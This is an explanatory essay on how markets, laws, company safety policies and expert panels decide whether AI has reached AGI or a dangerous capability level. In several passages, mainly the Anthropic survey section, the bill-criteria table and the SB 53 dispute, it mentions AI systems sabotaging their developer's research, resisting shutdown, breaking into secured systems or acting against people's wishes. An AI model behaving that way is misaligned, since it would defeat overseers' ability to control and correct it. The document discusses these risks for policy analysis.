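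A menswear writer told *Wired* that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people would not think of it as one. Voters in the market were supposed to apply both the technical definition and the common understanding, which led to different conclusions. "AGI" has the same problem, and people also disagree about its technical definition.

Alexander thinks Polymarket's procedure has broken down only once, over whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States. Traders who had bet on "yes" pushed for a ruling when few people were voting and Polymarket's staff were out of the office. With two minutes left in the vote, an employee announced that the answer should be "no". Voters almost always follow these announcements, but they had no time to switch, so the company changed its recommendation to "yes", and 99% of the final vote was for "yes". A large majority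 in such a vote can therefore be very weak evidence that the answer is right, because it may only show that everyone knew which side was going to win.

The two exchanges can also reach different results from the same facts. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, traders put about $57 million into contracts on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform, roughly 700 times the amount in Polymarket's OpenAI question by June. She danced in the background of the halftime show and mouthed the lyrics, but had no microphone. Polymarket counted this as a performance, according to *It's Not On The House*, a law firm's analysis (Adams, 2026). Kalshi's rules excluded dancing without singing, but it was unclear whether she had sung. Kalshi used its discretion to settle ambiguous cases and paid everyone the last traded price, 26 cents for "yes" and 74 cents for "no".

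Settling a market at its last traded price limits the damage from a wrong ruling, since neither side loses everything. This might suit an ambiguous announcement of AGI. But if traders expect it, they will bet on the final price rather than on whether the event happened, and somebody with enough money can influence that price. One trader who had backed "yes" complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator, and asked for about $3,700. The CFTC replied that prediction markets operate under their own rulebooks, which it doesn't write.

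### Changing the terms during trading

Exchanges often deal with an ambiguity by publishing a clarification while people are still trading. On 1 June 2026 Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, disclosed that it had sold some the previous week. Polymarket had a market on whether Strategy would sell any by 31 May. Trading was still open because of a dispute, and Hunter Guo, a student in London, bought thousands of "yes" contracts. Polymarket then clarified that "yes" would win only if news of the sale was public by the end of 31 May. Guo lost $35,000, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint. A total of 1,838 accounts had bet $3.8 million on "yes".

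Guo argues that, under the terms, the outcome depended on whether Strategy had sold bitcoin by the deadline, and it had. Experienced traders defended Polymarket because it had ignored late information in earlier disputes, and because a market might never close if new evidence could always reopen it. Both points are fair, but the precedents mainly helped people who already knew them. For others, the standard became clear only after they had acted, which was also Justice Douglas's complaint about obscenity law.

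A market on AI capability could easily face the same dispute. If a laboratory trained a model in December that met every criterion and revealed it in February, the people resolving a market that closed at the end of December would have to decide whether to use the date of the achievement or the date of the announcement. OpenAI's IMO model was unreleased when the company announced its score, so outsiders depended on OpenAI to say when it had built the model.

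Kalshi had a similar dispute after American forces captured Maduro in January 2026. It opened a market on who would "officially" lead Venezuela on 1 June, and most traders backed Delcy Rodríguez, the interim president. On 15 April Kalshi said that contracts on Maduro would pay out if they expired that day, because Venezuelan institutions still recognised him as the constitutional president even though he was in jail in New York. The price of those contracts rose sharply.

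A month earlier, a trader had written on Kalshi's forum about finding a "serious mispricing opportunity" and then pointed out the ambiguity to Kalshi's staff. Kalshi says traders can't exploit their own reports, because they can't predict the clarification. But they can profit without predicting it reliably. If a contract costs 10 cents and there is a 30% chance that a ruling will make it worth a dollar, a trader who buys it gains 20 cents on average. People who read the terms closely can therefore profit from an ambiguous market, even if they know nothing special about Venezuela. In June 2026 the CFTC proposed rules that list "settlement ambiguity" as a possible reason to prohibit a contract.

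The opposite policy of always following the written terms also causes trouble. Kalshi once ran a market on how many people watched the Oscars, to be settled by the first figure from a major news source. The *New York Times* published a number within minutes and a higher one the next day. Kalshi used the first number, so traders who had predicted the true audience size lost.

### How doubt about the resolver changes the price

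Traders buy a contract for what they expect it to pay, and the payment depends on the ruling. Let p be the chance that the event happens and e the chance that the resolver gets the answer wrong, whichever way it goes. Ignoring fees and interest, the fair price of a contract that pays one dollar is

price = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

If the event has a 30% chance and the resolver errs 20% of the time, the price is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38 cents. Of this, 24 cents comes from cases where the event happens and the resolver says so, and 14 cents from cases where it doesn't happen but the resolver says it did. Someone who reads the price as the probability of the event therefore overestimates it by eight percentage points.

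A reader who knows the resolver's error rate, e, can calculate the chance of the event, p, as p = (price − e) / (1 − 2e). But hardly anyone knows the error rate. A price of 38 cents corresponds to a 38% chance if the resolver is never wrong, 35% if it is wrong 10% of the time and 30% if it is wrong 20% of the time. If the resolver is wrong half the time, the price is 50 cents whatever the chance of the event.

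Resolution errors distort prices most for unlikely events. If an event has a 2% chance of happening and the market has a 5% chance of resolving incorrectly, the fair price is 6.8 cents, more than three times the true probability. In June 2026, Polymarket's price for an OpenAI announcement was 12 cents, which would imply a real chance of about 8% at the same error rate.

A resolver may make one kind of error more often than the other. If it never accepts a false claim but rejects a fifth of true ones, a $1 contract on an event with a 30% chance is worth 24 cents, compared with 38 cents if it also accepted a fifth of false claims. Staff might err this way if they refuse to rule "yes" without an explicit statement, which Kalshi's terms for any company require.

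The error rate across all markets is probably very low. Alexander estimates that Polymarket settles about 1,000 markets a month and Kalshi nearly 5,000, so a handful of famous disputes is little evidence about the average market. But many of those markets are about sport, where the result is usually obvious. A question about AGI is much more likely to be disputed, so the overall error rate is a poor guide to the risk of a wrong ruling on it.

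The price of a market on a company's announcement depends on the company's behaviour as well as the resolver's. Suppose that OpenAI has a 30% chance of building AGI before some deadline, and that it would announce AGI 60% of the time if it succeeded and 10% of the time if it didn't. The chance of an announcement is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 25%. If the resolver errs 20% of the time, a contract that pays $1 is worth 35 cents. Doubling the chance of AGI to 60% would raise the price only to 44 cents. The price would also reach 44 cents, without any progress in AI, if OpenAI changed its publicity plans and the chance of a premature announcement rose from 10% to about 31%.

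## Can laws and safety policies depend on a judgement that AI is advanced?

AI developers and the people whom a dangerous system might harm can't opt out of a law, whereas a trader who distrusts a market's resolver can stay out of the market. If an official wrongly decides that a model has crossed a legal threshold, the developer may have to stop work or pay a fine, and if the official wrongly decides that it hasn't, safeguards will be applied too late.

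### What a legal trigger needs

American courts can strike down a law for being too vague. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court said a law must let a person of ordinary intelligence know what it prohibits, and must give officials and juries standards to apply so that they treat like cases alike. A ban on AGI that relied on a regulator's recognition of AGI would have trouble meeting either requirement. Before training a model, OpenAI couldn't tell whether a regulator would see it as Brockman saw Astra or as Walsh did. A regulator who agreed with Brockman about Astra might also apply a different idea of AGI to a rival's model a month later.

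Courts tolerate more vagueness in commercial regulation than in criminal law. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court upheld a town's requirement that shops get a licence before selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It did so partly because businesses can study the rules beforehand and ask officials to clarify them. The Court added that a law is less likely to trap innocent people if it punishes only those who knew what they were doing. A loose description of advanced AI might therefore be acceptable in a reporting requirement but too vague for a law that sends people to prison.

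*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is a closer parallel to the problem with AGI. A sentencing law lengthened prison terms for people with earlier convictions for crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The Supreme Court had tried to interpret the phrase in four earlier cases, and lower courts still disagreed about it. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate its risk, regardless of what the defendant had actually done. The Court struck the phrase down but said that laws may still apply a qualitative standard to real conduct. By that reasoning, a regulator who examines a finished model is in a stronger legal position than one who has to predict what a planned model will do.

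A court must also be able to review the agency's reasoning. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a federal agency has to examine the relevant data and explain how the facts it found support its choice. A judge could not check this if the agency wrote only "we used the model for a week and it is plainly AGI". Recording the tasks, the results and the agency's answers to the developer's objections would make its reasoning reviewable, even though the last step was still a judgement.

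### Counting operations instead of judging intelligence

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must test the models adversarially, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this requires comparing models, the Act adds a simpler test. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it.

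Engineers can estimate the number before they begin. For a standard language model, training compute is roughly

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) that the model uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of pieces, or tokens, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ and crosses it.

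A provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In the notice, it may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, which the Commission can accept or reject. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. In that case it has to consider a list of criteria that includes benchmark results, autonomy, the ability to learn new tasks and the number of users. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons, and it can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts.

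The number therefore mainly determines who bears the burden of proof. Above 10²⁵ operations, the provider has to explain why its model is an exception, and below it the Commission has to make the case for including the model. In Kaplow's terms, the Act combines a rule with a standard, and it gets much of the benefit of each because most developers can easily tell whether they are over the threshold, while officials can still deal with a model that the drafters did not foresee.

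California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect in January 2027 and uses the same two figures. Revenue is a poor measure of what a model can do, but it identifies companies that can afford compliance staff. A well-funded laboratory that has trained an enormous model but has nothing to sell therefore faces lighter duties.

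These numbers appeal mainly because nobody has to decide whether a model is intelligent to apply them. But SB 53 still leaves some judgement to the companies. It uses operations and revenue to identify large developers, then requires them to publish and follow a framework that states how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

### What training compute misses

Engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by researchers including several from Epoch AI, estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations would take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ two years later, and a law with a threshold fixed at 10²⁵ would no longer cover it.

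An early example is V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The model used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Epoch estimates that the original GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. V3 did better on most tests, but the EU's presumption would apply only to GPT-4.

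Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does while working on a problem. OpenAI trained Astra only once, but the model's score on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness was 17.5% at one reasoning setting and 62.7% at another. A regulator who knew only the training compute couldn't have told which score to expect.

Some dangerous abilities don't need much compute. A model trained on genetic sequences might help someone design a pathogen but be useless for anything else. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI allowed for this by setting a lower reporting threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

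Lawmakers can choose other quantities that are easy to count, but those also miss some systems. Another part of the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems, which must have at least 500 users in the department each year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that some of the most powerful systems may be available to only a few people. The definition also leaves out systems still in research and testing, which may be the hardest to monitor.

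These faults matter less if a threshold only decides which models to examine more closely. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using compute as a first filter, not as the basis for choosing safeguards. If the filter flags a model by mistake, its developer has to do some extra paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is more serious. The Commission's power to designate smaller models is meant to catch those the filter misses, but someone still has to notice them.

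### Laws and bills that name AGI or superintelligence

Congress has put the term AGI into law without defining it. Section 1535 of the same defence act required the Secretary of Defense to create a committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026 (reproduced in AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The committee must write a policy for AI systems "that approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", study which technologies could lead to such systems and assess whether adversaries are pursuing them. The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI.

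A Senate version of the provision defined AGI, according to the text on congress.wiki, as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems built for specific tasks. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, quotes the same words and confirms that the enacted text has no definition. The Senate wording was a weak test. It had the same problem with "most" as the Charter, and "potential" might have covered a model that would match people only after another year's work.

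Leaving AGI undefined does little harm because the section binds nobody outside the Pentagon, and the committee can discuss several ideas of AGI without choosing one. The committee has to meet every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and it ends on 31 December that year. It may do too little, because it has no dedicated staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June 2026 that it existed. Without a definition, Congress will also find it harder to object if the report concentrates on the AI systems that are easiest to write about.

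Senate bill S. 2938 defines "artificial superintelligence" but bases its heaviest duty on the amount of computation used to train a model. According to Congress Docket's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program*, the definition covers long periods of autonomous operation, superhuman cognitive performance across domains and the potential for self-modification to escape human control. Developers would have to submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for government testing, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for releasing such a model without complying. The Department of Energy would then help Congress to evaluate the risk of superintelligence. A developer would know from its own records whether it had to take part, and its liability would not depend on whether officials judged a model to be superintelligent.

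The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by contrast, would make a criminal offence depend on a judgement that AI is superintelligent. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Descriptions of the ban's scope differ.

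| Account of the bill | What would count as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| The sponsors' summary, before introduction | A system that can, or easily could be made to, "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| *The Standard*, on the House bill | AI that is better than people at most kinds of mental work, or that could act to destroy humanity or take away its power |
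| Crowell & Moring, a law firm | Criteria that include speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without authorization and continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down |

The accounts come from the sponsors, The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). They may partly describe different clauses or drafts, but the differences could determine who goes to prison. Aguilera Briones tested a claim close to "match or exceed" across "a broad range" of tasks, and found that it held under a performance definition when the chosen tasks were broad enough. A prosecutor could reasonably argue that Astra met that wording on the day the sponsors announced it, but would find it much harder to argue that Astra surpasses people in most fields.

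*The Standard* reports that the prison terms would apply to people who act recklessly. This helps with fair notice, because to be convicted a developer would have to ignore a known risk that its model fell under the ban. But when informed people disagree as widely as they did about Astra, nearly every leading developer knows of some such risk. The law firm's criteria would work better in court, because a tester can try to shut a system down and record what it does, and a jury can understand the result.

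The bill would also temporarily pause advanced AI development, using a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations that a new department would adjust each year. The pause was meant to stop a lot of work quickly, so the drafters used a number rather than the kind of description they used to identify what they feared. Both versions of the bill were still in committee when *The Standard* described them. Crowell & Moring expected the new Democratic majorities to push for AI legislation after the November elections but thought divided government made the result uncertain.

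Some other bills depend on risk or harm instead of intelligence. The FRONTIER Act, as the law firm describes it, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown once AI systems had caused certain catastrophic incidents. An incident is far easier to prove than a risk, but waiting for one means the shutdown comes after harm has begun.

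### "Super Intelligence" in the White House and in diplomacy

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The order defines the new term as the technologies "encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing federal statute (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). That statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set (Mondaq, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*), so the new term includes spam filters.

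The order's name for AI therefore sets no milestone. It doesn't alter statutes, existing regulations or contracts, but it could confuse later readers. An agency would have to call a film recommender "super intelligence" in its reports while Congress considered a bill to ban superintelligence. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new statutory definition. The White House wants the definition to reflect the "continuously advancing technological frontier", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'*. If the definition moved with the frontier, a company's model could start or stop meeting it without the company changing anything.

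Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same day. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a committee of each company's board. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. The long passages quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* refer to the companies' "technology" and "models" but don't define super intelligence.

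Without a definition, each company decides which of its models the promises cover. A company could apply the controls to its flagship model and leave out a smaller one that is good at hacking, and an auditor couldn't use the accord's title to object. For now this matters little in practice, because the accord has no penalties and the promised controls make sense for any powerful model. The accord suggests that Congress or regulators might later turn the steps into law, and they would then need to specify which companies and models have to comply.

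The United States and China had announced talks a few days earlier. The American side called them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither name came with a published definition. Under Trump's order the two names mean the same thing, but the order binds only the American executive branch, so it doesn't define the subject of the talks for China.

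Diplomats can talk usefully without agreeing on what "superintelligence" means, and may find the vagueness convenient. The vagueness is a bigger problem for the AI incident channel that the two governments also announced. If an AI agent from one country breaks into a hospital network in the other, officials need to know within hours whether to use the channel. A list of the kinds of event that require a call, such as loss of control over an agent or an attack on critical infrastructure, would do more for safety than an agreed definition of superintelligence.

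Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, uses a test rather than a name to decide which models it covers. EDUCAUSE Review's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* describes a classified benchmarking process, a category of "covered frontier model" and a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before release. Secret tests are harder to train for, but developers can't foresee the result and outsiders can't check whether officials treated two similar models alike. Because developers can decline the review, a mistaken designation does them little harm. If Congress made the review compulsory, it would need to publish at least which kinds of ability put a model in the category.

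### Asking the staff at Anthropic

Developers' safety policies have relied much more openly on judgement. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic worried that a model with this ability could speed up AI development and might have more chances to undermine the company's research.

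Anthropic first relied on automated tests to show that its models fell short. By the time of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, those tests could no longer show this clearly. The model's system card, the safety report published with it, used a survey of 18 staff, most of them among the company's heaviest users of its coding tool. None thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher's job. Two called it a near-complete replacement, with significant caveats. Half said it had at least doubled their productivity.

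In February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 people whether better tools and software around Claude Opus 4.6 could turn it into a drop-in replacement within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. The median respondent again said their productivity had doubled, and estimates ranged from 30% to 700%. Staff thought the model still struggled to manage a vague week-long task by itself and to understand the organisation's priorities.

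That unanimous count came after follow-up questions. Some respondents' first answers suggested that the model had reached the threshold or soon would. Anthropic questioned them again and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or was more pessimistic on reflection. It also warned that such assessments would become more ambiguous.

Critics objected that Anthropic was polling a handful of its own employees about whether it had to accept a burden. The sample size is a fair complaint, because even if the 16 had been a random sample of qualified staff, a count of zero would only show with 95% confidence that no more than about 17% of such staff disagreed (1 − 0.05^(1/16)). The employees may also own shares in the company and want its models released. But they knew what a junior researcher there does all day, which few outsiders do.

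A follow-up that questions only the people who answered "yes" is a more specific problem, because it can't correct mistaken "no" answers. Suppose that 100 people answer a survey, that 30 would say "yes" after careful thought and 70 would say "no", and that a tenth of each group misreads the question. The first count is 34 "yes" answers, of which 27 are considered and seven are mistaken. If the company questions only those 34 people again, the count falls to 27, but three people who should have said "yes" are still counted as "no". To correct errors in both directions, the company would have to question everyone again, or a random sample of both the "yes" and "no" respondents.

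Anthropic then moved away from the method. The third version of its safety policy, in force from 24 February 2026, focused on speeding up AI research as a whole rather than replacing one junior researcher. For its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic still surveyed 18 people but put most weight on whether its models' abilities were improving faster than the earlier trend. One respondent thought the model could already replace a junior researcher, and Anthropic held no clarifying conversations that time.

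In September 2026 Anthropic published another measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. This measure covers far more work than 16 opinions do and gives a trend that others can follow. But somebody still had to decide what counts as leading, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to rate its progress.

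Anthropic also reduced its need to judge whether a model had passed the threshold. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to report on the sabotage risk of every later model that was clearly more capable, regardless of that judgement. Passing the threshold would have required much the same analysis, so that safeguard was already in place even if the staff were wrong about Opus 4.6.

### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

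OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranks dangerous abilities as High or Critical. In its 2025 version, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical requires them during development too. The thresholds are descriptions, not scores, so someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how good a defence has to be.

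On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). On 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. If OpenAI had waited for that designation before taking precautions, staff would have spent another 25 days working with a Critical model under the older controls.

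Other decisions have also been precautionary. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't clearly rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon, though it had not concluded that the model would. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity.

That last decision led to a dispute under SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model acting on its own against people's wishes, and that the company had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The group was holding the company to the framework's wording, much as Microsoft's lawyers might have done with the AGI clause. Since California law now requires large developers to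 follow their published frameworks, a loosely written trigger can become a legal problem for the company that wrote it.

### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI's Charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The details would depend on the case, but the Charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

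OpenAI would have to make a forecast, because its help would be useless once the rival had succeeded. That forecast would depend on what counts as success. In Metaculus's October forecasts, the chance that somebody would succeed within two years was better than even under the criteria for weakly general AI, but not under the harder set of criteria.

The condition is also about one project. Suppose there is a 75% chance that someone builds AGI within two years, and that three rivals are equally likely to get there first. Each has a 25% chance, so none meets the condition, even though AGI is probably imminent. A close race is what the promise was meant to prevent, yet the closer the race, the less likely any one competitor is to pass 50%. (The Charter calls this only a typical condition, so OpenAI could choose a better one.)

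OpenAI would also have to admit that it was losing and that its competitor deserved trust. OpenAI does not appear to have acted on the promise or formally withdrawn it. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has reached AGI, no competitor can get there first, so the condition can no longer be met. The promise names no outside judge and sets no review date, so outsiders can do little except ask the company for its view.

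### Acting before anyone is sure

OpenAI's August decision is easier to defend than any declaration of AGI, because a precaution needs less certainty than a verdict. Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous ability. If a developer adds safeguards and the model turns out not to need them, the cost is C. If it leaves them out and the model does need them, the cost is L. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)C and the expected cost of waiting is pL, so acting is better when

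p > C / (C + L).

With C = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 10%. A team that thinks there is a 15% chance that its model can break into well-defended systems should add the safeguards, even though it thinks the model probably can't. With L = 99, the threshold falls to 1%. If the two errors are equally bad, it rises to 50%, which is close to the probability people usually require before they accept that something has happened.

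The formula assumes that safeguards would prevent the whole loss. If they would prevent only half of it, L falls from 9 to 4.5 and the line rises to about 18%. The line can therefore differ between safeguards. Logging a model's actions costs little and might be worthwhile at 2%, while halting its training might need 30%. A company that ties all its safeguards to a single "Critical" judgement may delay measures like logging while it debates whether to halt training.

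The calculation also gives a better way to read a staff survey. Suppose that before asking anyone, a company puts the chance that its model has a dangerous ability at 20%. Its staff would say "no" 95% of the time if the ability were absent and, because it is hard to notice, 50% of the time if it were present. After they say "no", the chance is

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 11.6%.

The staff are probably right, but with C = 1 and L = 9 the company should still add the safeguards. A survey can be decent evidence that a model is below a threshold, but that evidence can still be too weak to justify omitting the safeguards.

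This arithmetic is a reason to ask companies for more than "cannot rule out". Nobody can rule out much about a new model, so the phrase could mean a chance of one in a thousand or one in three. When a company uses it, outsiders can't tell whether the company is being careful or was late to act. Even a rough range, such as "between 10% and 40%", would let outsiders compare what the company believed with what it did.

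### Preventing abuse of precaution

A low threshold is easy to abuse. An official who dislikes a company needs only a modest suspicion to justify stopping its work. Nobody can measure L well for a catastrophe that has never happened, so anyone who assumes a large enough value can justify almost any precaution. With C = 1 and L = 1,000,000, a chance of about one in a million is enough to justify acting. Developers can misuse precaution too, by citing it to withhold a model from competitors' customers or by warning of a model's danger to advertise its power.

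Honest people can also set different thresholds for acting because they tend to count only the harms that would fall on them. If C is 1 and L is 9, the public would want action at a probability of 10%. A developer that would bear only a tenth of the loss would wait until the probability reached 1 / (1 + 0.9), or about 53%. An official who bears none of the harm from a needless pause has the opposite bias and may act on almost any suspicion.

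The best reply is to let people act on a judgement and then make them defend it. When they act, they should state their reasons, including the ability they fear, the evidence and the rough size of C and L. These reasons can leave out secrets and attack methods, and they let others notice when an official treats two similar models differently. The developer or the people at risk should be able to ask someone outside the dispute, such as an independent panel, to review the decision, although choosing the panel's members raises its own problems. The reviewer has to decide only whether the evidence supported a chance above the line, not whether the model is AGI.

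An expiry date limits the harm from a mistaken emergency order. The order might lapse after 60 days unless the official renews it with evidence gathered in that time. A shorter pause is also easier to justify. A two-month pause might do 1 unit of harm and a year-long pause 6. With L still at 9, the suspicion needed to justify a pause is then 10% for two months and 40% for a full year. An official with a 15% suspicion could order the two-month pause and run tests during it, which would give better grounds for lifting or extending it.

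Expiry dates work only if renewal takes some effort. American national emergencies end after a year unless the president continues them, but presidents have continued the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. The EU's reassessment of designated models has the reverse weakness, since a designation stays in place until the provider asks for a review and brings new reasons. It seems fairer to make officials bring new evidence when they want to extend an order that stops a company's work. Less burdensome measures, such as logging or a report on sabotage, are different, and it makes more sense to leave them in place until the developer shows they are unnecessary.

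## Who should decide when the judges disagree?

An independent panel can review an emergency order, or a company's claim to have built AGI, only if somebody has already decided how the panel will work. Microsoft and OpenAI published almost nothing about how theirs would work. A drafter who wanted to do better would have to make about ten choices, each to prevent a different failure.

Suppose a licence ends once a three-member panel finds that a developer's system meets the Charter's definition of AGI. If the developer appoints all three members, it can pick people who already agree with it. The two sides could instead appoint one member each and have those two choose the third, although the third member then decides any close case. A conflict-of-interest rule stops members who own shares in either company from voting for their own benefit. The panel should also be able to set its own tasks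 for the system and read the logs, because members who see only the developer's demonstration can't tell what it left out.

The wording of the question can decide the result even when nobody changes their mind. The Charter's definition has two main conditions, and the three members might judge them like this:

| Member | Highly autonomous? | Outperforms people at most valuable work? | AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
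| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The system qualifies as AGI if the panel votes on each condition separately, but not if it votes directly on the conclusion. Unless the contract specifies which vote counts, the panel's chair can determine the outcome by choosing what to put to the vote.

The contract should also say how many panel members must agree. Requiring unanimity guards against a rash finding but lets one member block a sound one. Members also need a burden of proof so they know how to vote when they are unsure. Without it, two members who both see a 60% chance that the system qualifies might vote in opposite ways. A deadline prevents the side that expects to lose from stalling. The contract should also specify what happens if the panel can't agree, because a party that benefits from deadlock might try to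 cause it, for example by refusing to appoint its member. If the panel publishes its reasons, both sides can check that it answered the right question. An appeal can correct a mistake, but it delays the final answer.

### Dating recessions

A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private non-profit organisation, decides when American recessions begin and end. Its members use their experience to assess a range of published monthly measures, including employment, income and industrial production, without fixed weights. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. An extreme result on depth, spread or duration can partly make up for a weak one on another. In 2020 activity fell so far and so widely that the committee counted a decline of only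 two months as a recession.

Many people use a simpler rule that counts two consecutive quarters of falling gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy, as a recession. Almost all advanced countries other than the United States and Japan use it, according to the Belfer Center's *What Determines When a Recession Is a Recession*. But Wall, in *How Economists Define and Determine Recessions*, describes the rule as a way to apply the definition, not the definition itself, which makes it a proxy.

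Anyone can apply the two-quarter rule as soon as the GDP figures come out, but the rule is crude. It would have missed the recession of 2001, which did not include two consecutive quarters of decline. It would also count two consecutive quarterly declines of 0.1% as a recession, but not a single quarterly decline of 3%. In 2022, after GDP had shrunk for two quarters, Financial Advisor's *There's No U.S. Recession Until an Obscure Panel of Eggheads Says* predicted harsh criticism if the committee didn't quickly declare a recession. As of October 2025, the committee had dated no recession later than the one in 2020.

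The NBER committee is slow because it waits until it has no doubt and until statisticians have made their usual revisions. Since 1980 it has taken between four and 21 months to announce a turning point, averaging about seven months for the start of a recession and 15 for the end. On 26 November 2001 it announced that a recession had begun in March, and it later decided that the recession had ended that November. Because it waits, the committee hasn't had to change any date it has announced since it was created in 1978.

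The committee meets in secret, and the NBER's president appoints its members. Robert Hall chaired it for 46 years. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes the GDP figures, explains on its website that the government nevertheless leaves the decision to this private body. People probably accept this partly because the members have little obvious reason to prefer one month over another.

### Ruling on credit defaults

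The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body, created the framework for panels whose members often have money at stake. A credit default swap resembles insurance on a debt. The seller pays the buyer if a company or government suffers a "credit event", such as bankruptcy. Before 2009, each buyer had to claim from its own seller, and one seller's refusal could disrupt a chain of other contracts. Now five regional Determinations Committees decide whether a credit event has occurred, once for everybody who trades on the standard terms.

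The members are mostly large banks. DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026) lists seven global dealers, including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, and three investment firms. An eighth dealer, Mizuho, votes in four of the five regions, so those four have 11 votes each. Two clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers, take part without voting.

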